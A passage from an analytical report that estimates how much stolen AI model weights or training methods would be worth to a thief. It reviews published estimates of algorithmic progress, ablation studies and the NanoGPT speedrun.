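Open-weight models can also reduce the value of stolen training methods. In the main example, the thief trails the frontier by 7.1 months even after adopting the stolen methods. If open-weight models trailed the frontier by six months, the thief could download a better model than any it could train. To beat the open-weight models, it would need more than about a quarter of the frontier developer's compute. This doesn't apply if the thief is the leading open-weight developer, since the free models are then its own.

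A thief with few chips can get around this by stealing methods for improving finished models and applying them to open-weight models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that fine-tuning and prompting techniques are cheap enough for small teams, or even individuals, to use on public models without training one from scratch. The calculation does not cover these methods because it measures a method's value by the training compute saved.

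### Why the largest developer stays ahead

In the main example, the thief matches the snapshot after a year, but by then the frontier developer is again 15 times ahead. This fits the pattern Pilz and colleagues describe, in which capabilities spread while the biggest spender stays ahead. Their model is more general and has no fixed growth rates. In it, an AI model's performance depends on the developer's compute budget, which depends on its spending. Over time, each dollar buys more compute and each unit of compute yields more performance. They first assume that developers spend a constant amount, have equal access to improvements and can use only models they trained themselves.

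A thief who uses stolen weights breaks the assumption that developers use only their own models. Stealing methods brings the thief closer to the equal access to methods that Pilz and colleagues first assumed, then dropped because leading developers were publishing less. They also consider the case where leading developers increase their spending faster than others, which widens the gap further. A ceiling on how much better models can usefully get would shrink the biggest spender's lead.

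### What a multiple of compute is worth

The calculation measures everything in effective compute, but a thief cares about what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula for the error a well-proportioned model makes when it predicts text:

error = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is effective compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Under this formula, a threefold gain in effective compute from stolen methods cuts the rest of the error by 16%, and a sixfold gain cuts it by 24%. Closing the whole 15-fold gap between the thief and the frontier developer in the main example would cut it by 34%.

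The removable error also shrinks by about a third each year in the main example, as everyone's compute grows. A threefold gain in compute therefore reduces the thief's error by less each year, even if the thief keeps that gain permanently.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the same thing can happen even when the gap in compute keeps growing. They compared developers who keep increasing their spending with someone who always spends $1,000 on training. The difference in error between their models widens at first and then narrows. With the main figures Gundlach and colleagues used, it peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was last enough to train a leading model. But their comparison with released models was inconclusive. When they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or even growing. They were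 also unsure whether the result holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, since these learn more than how to predict a fixed body of human text.

The choice of measure makes a large difference here. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, but that on many measures without a limit it never does. In one of the paper's examples, two software engineers use AI models to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible. Once cheap models make hardly any, this engineer has little reason to pay for an expensive one. The other wants a model that can work alone for as long as possible,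 and keeps benefiting from better models.

The same distinction applies to a thief. A lasting threefold gain in compute keeps its value if the thief wants to take on ever longer projects, but if it wants a model for one fixed task, the gain is worth less each year as the thief's own models approach the limit of what the task requires. Fogelson and colleagues treat contests that only the best model can win, such as one for a government contract, as a separate case. Neither stolen asset helps a thief win such a contest if its model is still behind the best one.

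These results describe the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence could take a long time. They also assume that everyone benefits from better methods. If leading developers keep their methods secret, others catch up more slowly, but they still catch up on limited measures as long as some progress is shared.

### Changing the assumptions

Compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of computing for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If these investments don't bring in enough revenue, companies may cut back sharply. If spending stopped growing and only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips remained, stolen weights in the main example would last almost 23 months instead of 12, and stolen methods would cut the lag by 9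 months instead of 5. Slower growth makes both thefts more valuable because the thief takes longer to make up the same gap.

When the thief could match the stolen model on its own depends on how fast its own compute grows, not on the frontier developer's growth. If export controls held the thief to doubling its compute each year while its rivals' compute kept growing fivefold, the weights would last 18 months. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much so far, and thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

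The calculation also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, but some important methods save more in large runs. A thief with few chips would get less than the full multiplier from these methods, and its own models would improve more slowly, which is another reason for it to prefer weights.

Representing a developer's methods by a single lag in years is probably the crudest simplification. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how efficiently each developer turned compute into performance, after allowing for release dates. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and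 Microsoft about 60 times. At *a* = 3, that difference would put DeepSeek three years behind Microsoft, which is hard to believe. The estimates also reflect better data and the use of larger models as teachers. Weak evidence also suggests that developers who concentrate on small models get more out of their compute.

For DeepSeek and OpenAI, the results are closer to the one-year lag in the main example. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply that OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, or 1.9 times when the comparison includes only major developers. At *a* = 3, these ratios correspond to methods lags of 17 and 7 months. Both figures are very uncertain because the estimate for OpenAI is very imprecise and depends on outsiders' guesses about how much compute the company used.

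Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release date, major developers' models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this variation may reflect fine-tuning for particular subjects or luck in training. A thief who steals one model's recipe might therefore get one much better or worse than the company's average.

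Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This suggests that *K* usually matters more than *τ*, and that the main example may overstate the importance of methods, since compute makes up only 59% of the gap there on a logarithmic scale. With *K* = 50, compute's share is 78%. But their comparison over time probably overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier. It starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which used 10 to 50 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates. They also left out reasoning models. When they included the few in their data, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute.

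The figures so far are for a single theft. Banerjee suggests a thief might have only "one chance", because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. If the thief can steal repeatedly, the shelf life of any one snapshot matters less, because the thief can replace it. In the main example, a thief with permanent access to the frontier developer's methods would always trail by about seven months because it has fewer chips. A thief who stole new weights at least every seven months would never be further behind than that, and would usually be closer. With *K* = 50, it would need new weights only every 17 months.

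## Statistical estimates of how fast algorithms improve

The main example assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Published estimates of this factor range from about 3 to 60. Some of the spread comes from limited data, and the rest from differences in what the studies measure. The rate at which a stolen model loses its value also differs from the rate that makes stolen methods worth having.

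### Catching up and pushing ahead

Aaron Scher separates the rate of catch-up progress from the rate of frontier progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models for a given amount of compute. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

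Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing the results of training runs that never happened, such as one using 2012 methods and 2023 compute. Researchers usually estimate those results by comparing models of different sizes built with the same recipe and extending the trend.

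Catch-up progress can be faster because followers know that the capability is possible, may have heard how the leader achieved it, and can train on answers from the leader's model.

A stolen model stops being exclusive once others can match it, so how long it stays exclusive depends on catch-up progress. The value of stolen methods depends on how far the leader's private methods are ahead of the thief's, and therefore on frontier progress. The earlier calculation used one rate for both. In its main example, the thief started 15 times behind the stolen model and took 12 months to match it. If threefold frontier progress sets the size of that gap but catch-up progress determines how fast the thief closes it, the thief needs 9.6 months when catch-up progress is sixfold a year, 7.4 months when it is 16-fold and 5.7 months when it is 60-fold.

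The shortest of these times applies only to a very capable thief. The highest catch-up rates come from tracking whichever developer matches a capability with the least compute, and most developers need more.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The researchers compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. To separate methods from compute, they started with a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow:

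error = *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that a newer model performs as if it had more weights and more data than it has, by factors that grow at a steady rate. Fitting the formula to the 231 models gives the two growth rates. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two. For example, if better methods doubled both the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

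The result was the doubling time of 8.4 months given earlier, which people often round to a threefold gain a year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models held out of the fitting gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading summary for governments, cites a 2024 study for a rate of two- to sixfold a year, which matches the interval for the main estimate. If this is the same study, the report's figure relies on data that end in 2023.

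Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal survey of these estimates, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Using updated data, the survey gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

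The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. It also relies on extending the fitted trend well beyond the observed data. The trend implies that improvements in methods from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute, but the researchers found no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though they had too little data to rule out a modest one.

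### A common scale for many tests

Newer models soon get nearly every question right on older tests, so few tests can compare models several years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, chosen to best reproduce the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided other models link the tests they did take.

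To estimate algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability and *F* is its training compute. The constant *k* is how much capability increases with more compute, and *b* represents the quality of the methods, including the data.

They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models of different sizes built with the same recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. They then used *k* to calculate *b* for every other model with a known amount of compute. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.

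Now hold capability fixed for a year. If *b* rises by 0.297, *k* ln *F* must fall by 0.297, so ln *F* falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

which Ho and colleagues round to sixfold a year. Their range is 1 to 50.

The most capable model at a given date may lead because of a very large training run, even if its methods are ordinary. Ho and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using the models with the highest *b* at each date, regardless of overall capability. They estimated an improvement of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

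The ranges are wide mainly because *k* depends on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and progress of about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20-fold. A low *k* raises the estimate because more of the growth in capability then counts as the result of better methods, and because a given improvement in methods then replaces more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

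On the same scale, the capability of the best models grew by about 0.55 a year, of which better methods account for roughly 0.3. By this estimate, a stolen model would still fall behind at about half the usual speed if developers stopped adding compute.

### The cheapest model at each level

Scher's method for measuring catch-up progress is simpler. It uses models released from March 2023 to September 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and their scores on an index that the company Artificial Analysis calculates from ten tests. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, Scher selected every model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell.

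The median slope was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Other ways of selecting the models mostly gave estimates between 10-fold and 100-fold.

The estimates vary widely between levels. At level 50 the compute requirement fell only twofold a year, but that slope is based on just two models. At level 45 it fell 30,000-fold a year. The line for that level starts in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. The slope stays very steep even without Grok 3, but leaving out level 45 cuts the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold barely changes, so it is the safer figure.

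Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without those two models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong, though he still thought that removing two models changed the average a lot. He also agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

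Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide a check that relies less on statistics. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. If the two had been equally good, the training compute needed for a given level of ability would have fallen at a rate of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole improvement, because the two base models, before any training in how to answer questions, were also very close in ability.

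The data that Mertens and colleagues used to compare developers can produce both low and high rates of improvement. They estimated that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period they studied, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those parts. The smallest training run that reached a fixed, fairly low score shrank 50-fold after January 2023 among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Since the data ended in March 2025, those falls amount to at least about sixfold and 60-fold a year.

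The first of these figures describes an average improvement, while the others track the most efficient model built by each date. That model's efficiency reflects shared progress, its developer's own techniques and perhaps luck. The most efficient model affects the value of a stolen snapshot only if its developer publishes the weights. Otherwise, the thief's own efficiency determines when the thief could have trained an equally good model.

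### Half-lives

The table converts the estimates into half-lives, using the formula from the simple model. The last column converts each study's stated range in the same way.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Half-life in months | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pre-training only | 3-fold (rounded) | 7.6 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 4.6 | 2.1 to no fall at all |
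| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3.8 | 2.3 to 7.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 | 2.1 to 12 |
| Scher, median of levels | 16-fold | 3.0 | none given |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.0 | none given |

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on the compute for a model. A year later, the compute to match it would cost $33 million if algorithms became three times as efficient in that year, $17 million if they became six times as efficient, and $1.7 million if they became 60 times as efficient, ignoring any fall in chip prices. Only a well-funded company could afford to reproduce the model at the lowest rate, but a small company with the necessary data and engineers could do so at the highest.

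Scher's own estimate is 20-fold a year rather than 60-fold, after allowing for earlier research and the weaknesses of the method. Scher gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Epoch AI writes in its newsletter that this is the kind of judgement that might change from one day to the next.

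Scher and Shah disagreed more about the method than about the future. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, after training it with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year someone would reach nearly the same score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, but thought the index would exaggerate the real progress. Both predicted falls are much larger than threefold, though Scher's 80% range included a fall of only twofold.

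### Why falling prices measure something else

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the cost of running a model on a test to achieve a given score. For leading models, this cost fell by a factor of about five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This gives a half-life of 3.6 to 5.2 months for the cost of running a model, whereas the table above covers the cost of training one.

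The price of a test result is the number of tokens a model uses multiplied by the price per token, which depends on the cost of chips, the computing needed for each token and the seller's profit margin. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies compete to serve, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in price was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the figure for one test of graduate-level science questions as 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

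The similarity to the threefold estimate for pre-training may be partly a coincidence, because training and running costs can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it performs like a bigger one but is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for running a model tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. The price then falls sharply, but a competitor needs more training compute to copy the result.

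Prices per token can be even more misleading, because newer models often use many more tokens to produce an answer, so the price of a completed task falls more slowly than the price per token. Scher calculated that the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 82-fold a year. Scher treated the trends in running costs as a small reason to lower the estimate of catch-up progress.

A stolen model loses value to a heavy user as newer models become cheaper to run. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an equally capable open-weight model released two years later would need about a ninth as much computing for the same work. The thief could save money by switching to it, even though the stolen model still worked as well as before. Better software for running models would narrow the gap if it also worked with the stolen one.

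Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. A thief who keeps stealing the newest weights would therefore pay more and more to run them.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, made the latest estimate that combines the evidence, which is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It is a weighted average that gives half the weight to the price study and the other half to three estimates based on training compute. One of the four inputs is only 1.1-fold a year because it counts only improvements that help equally in small and large training runs. Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly AI models become cheaper to run as researchers, and did not include Scher's estimate or either of those from Ho and colleagues, so the result doesn't contradict Scher's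 much higher figures.

### What inflates the rate and what hides it

Distillation probably has the largest effect. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the usual figures count the small model's training compute and ignore the larger model's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, a reduction of more than 30-fold that required no better way of training the larger model. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. Scher included distilled models, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

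Scher's choice is better for estimating the shelf life of stolen weights, because a model that matches the stolen one ends the thief's advantage even if its developer made it by distillation. But if the stolen model hasn't been released, competitors can't train on its answers, and may take longer to match it than the catch-up figures imply. The thief can use those answers to help train its next model.

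Training aimed at tests inflates all of these estimates of the rate of progress. Developers of recent models have had more time to prepare for popular tests, and test questions may have ended up in the training data. The index that Scher used also includes tasks in which a model operates software tools. Hardly any developer trained for these in 2023, so older models score worse on them than they would have if their developers had tried. Epoch AI's survey reduces its estimate only slightly for this, because models that improve on tests usually improve at other things too. A thief with one task in mind should care about progress on that task, which could be much slower than progress on the index.

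Missing compute figures can make progress look faster or slower than it was. Scher had to leave out o1, for example, because OpenAI hasn't published its compute. The model would otherwise have been the first at Grok 3's level. If it used less compute, as it might have, the line would have started lower and sloped more gently. Shah thought that leaving out closed models would usually make progress look slower instead.

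Most of the available figures for training compute are estimates, and a method that looks for the model trained with the least compute tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold, largely because of mistaken entries for two models. Such errors distort the rate more when the models compared were released close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the estimated training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

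Gaps early in the data also make the slopes steeper. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker, cheaper models had probably reached some of those levels earlier. Scher gave the lowest levels less weight and found that those levels made little difference to the result.

The training figures also leave out the compute a reasoning model uses for each answer. Scher considers this minor when the concern is misuse, because a dangerous task may need few answers, and cites research in which models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah thinks running costs do matter for the economically useful tasks that current models can only just do. How much they matter depends on how heavily the thief uses the model, as with Ord's argument about running costs.

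Better data also account for some of the measured progress, possibly most of it. The 2012–2023 estimate can't show whether newer models needed less data because they learned more efficiently or because the data had improved. Epoch AI's survey compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to explain by changes in design. Careful data filtering and training on text generated by other models could explain part of the difference. Another part may come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs, which controlled experiments can test.

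### The rate that applies to stolen methods

These studies use released models, often with a published or estimated training budget, and the 2012–2023 study assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any one time, so none of them measures how far the leader's private methods are ahead of a thief's. The rates can still be used to convert an assumed lag into a multiple of compute. If a thief is six months behind, stealing the leader's methods helps as much as multiplying the thief's compute by 1.7 if algorithms improve threefold a year, by 2.4 if they improve sixfold, and by 3 if they improve ninefold.

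The 60-fold rate would give a factor of 7.7, which is almost certainly too high. Much of that rate may come from training models to imitate better ones (distillation), which the thief can already do with models on public sale. The leader gains less from distillation because it has no better model to imitate. The sixfold and ninefold estimates are more suitable because they exclude known distilled models, though neither is precise.

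Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence that private techniques matter for efficiency. Among major developers, company-specific advantages and shared progress contributed equally to the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach the fixed score. Since those advantages also come from data and teacher models, a thief who stole only the code would miss some of them. Knowing how to select and generate data might be as valuable as the model's design, and the finished data set might be even more valuable.

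Progress is also more uneven than yearly averages suggest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching from earlier designs to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, improved performance as much as using 7.2 times as much compute would have (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 45.7). That gain equals nearly two years of average progress. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so nobody needed to steal it, but a comparable idea that a company kept secret would be worth far more to a thief than the average rate suggests.

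## Controlled experiments on where the gains come from

The statistical studies measure how fast methods improve, but not whether the gains come from a few large ideas or many small ones. A stolen training recipe falls a little further behind each month if the gains come from many small ideas, but if they come from rare large ones, a recipe that includes the latest stays almost up to date until the next one is discovered. Researchers can investigate this by training models with and without a particular method.

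### Removing one method at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a working recipe, or replace it with an older version, and train the model again. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain that the study of models from 2012 to 2023 had inferred. They used a transformer with 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards, and measured how much compute it needed after each change to reach a fixed error in predicting web text.

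| Part of the recipe | Newer version and older version | Compute the older version needs, relative to the newer |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a workable range | Before each block of the model instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking each token's position in the text | Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
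| Mathematical function inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of the weight changes | Several common schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four of these parts, keeping the newer optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains suggests it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern transformer, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

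Their explanation is that the parts of a training recipe are adapted to each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car exaggerates how much engines alone have improved. For the same reason, a thief who adds one stolen technique to an older recipe may gain less than the original developer would lose by removing it.

Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other research for methods they couldn't easily test: twofold for dividing a model into experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total gain to about 76-fold, but the statistical estimate is still 290 times larger.

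### Why some gains grow with compute

Most of the missing progress may come from methods that save more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. For each design, the error fell towards an unavoidable minimum of about 1.9 along a curve of this form:

error − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants that depend on the design. *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the error by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to get the same 19% reduction. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

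The advantage was 7.9-fold at an error that even a very small run could reach, and 29-fold at a lower error. Extending the curves gives about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. But the four newer parts of the transformer saved roughly the same proportion at every size, as did the better optimiser.

The second gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute differently between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a tenfold increase in compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text. Under the rule that DeepMind researchers published with their Chinchilla model in 2022, both grow about 3.2-fold. The two rules give similar results in small runs. In larger runs, the older rule produces increasingly oversized and undertrained models, so switching to the newer one saves more compute.

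For a typical notable model of 2023, which took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the following gains over an LSTM:

- 352-fold from moving to an early transformer;
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla rule for 16% and everything else for 12%, so most of the explained progress came from two ideas.

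The exact figures are much less certain than that conclusion. The experiments reached only about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 100,000 times more compute. Even with the curves fixed at a point within the measured range, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted. Even so, the two large ideas accounted for most of the measured progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

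### What this means for a thief with few chips

For a method like the transformer, the simple model's multiplier is too high for a thief with few chips. On the fitted curves, a thief with a fiftieth of the frontier developer's compute would get less than a quarter of the developer's gain. If the developer's gain were several hundredfold, the thief's would still be large. But a thief limited to small runs would gain almost nothing from the Chinchilla rule. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis of this research, the Chinchilla rule and the older rule it replaced are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, while the Chinchilla rule cuts compute tenfold or more at the frontier.

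Such a thief also gains less from general progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have raised efficiency only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they assume for chips. Forethought used an earlier version of their paper, which had somewhat higher figures, to compare progress from 2017 to 2025. With training compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every seven months for developers whose compute kept growing. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the transformer.

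The transformer and the Chinchilla rule were never secret, but they indicate what secrecy could have been worth. If Google had kept the transformer secret and its competitors had still been using LSTMs in 2023, they would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to get the same result. They would probably have discovered the transformer long before then, though. Forethought points out that as computers get more powerful, even a badly built transformer beats an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers need less skill to notice that it works.

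Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen as the starting point. Take a series of transformers divided into experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, their methods seem to improve by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are twice as efficient from start to finish and don't improve at all. (The constant factor of two is an assumption. Forethought cites two papers that put the gain from experts at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both it grows with compute.)

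The value of stolen methods should be measured against the recipe the thief already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft "could compress years of AI progress", and cite the threefold yearly gain as evidence of how valuable methods are. But much of that gain may come from using the published transformer in ever larger training runs, which any developer with enough chips can do. Stolen methods would then be worth less than the yearly rate suggests, unless they included another idea as important as the transformer.

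### Better models or better data

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that tested the effect of data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold.

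Most of the collections came from the same web crawl, so much of the improvement came from better ways of extracting and choosing text. The 2025 collection, for example, used a small model to predict which documents would help. A thief could copy such a filter or take the finished collection, and either would probably be worth more than the model's design, at least in small runs. The advantage may shrink in large runs, because a large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the same documents many times. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the text was best.

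The researchers describe the gains from the model and the data as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for the model plus a fixed effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. Yet they estimated the gain from both changes together at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. A thief who took both the recipe and the data might therefore get much less than the product of their separate values.

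At 1.57-fold a year, a one-year lag in methods would be worth about half as much as in the simple model, which assumed a threefold rate. The researchers think their figure is too low for large developers. Their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale, and some recent changes exist mainly to keep very large runs from failing. These changes save no compute in a small run, but a developer might not be able to complete a large run without them.

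### A public contest in small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to the everyday work of improving a recipe. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and they publish the code for each record. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, contestants cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

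Many small or moderately difficult changes accounted for about 21-fold of this. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released software library. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7-fold, substantially adapted ones 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Somebody who had secretly copied only the contestants' own inventions would therefore have gained 1.6-fold in almost two years. The larger gains came from techniques already available to everyone, although contestants still had to find them and make them work.

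The 31-fold speed-up in 22 months is much faster than the progress in the other experiments, partly because the contest began with an old recipe and the first 20 records mainly caught up with published research. Faster software also cuts training time without reducing the number of calculations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

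A training recipe can keep improving in small steps long after it looks finished. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell again after observers thought it had levelled off, often through changes that nobody had published elsewhere. A collection of such changes could be worth stealing even if no single one is, but it can't be worth much more than it would cost to find equivalent ones. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI systems are also well suited to searching for small gains. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and cut the record in one branch of the contest from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, or 2%. The search used about 14,000 hours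 of chip time, and each trial would cost far more on a frontier model.

A description of a method can also be worth less than the working code. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), AI agents tried to reproduce each record starting from the previous one. They fell short of the human speed-ups even when given detailed explanations of the code changes. The agents used models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Newer models would presumably do better, because agents now set records themselves.

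### Whether small-scale gains survive in larger runs

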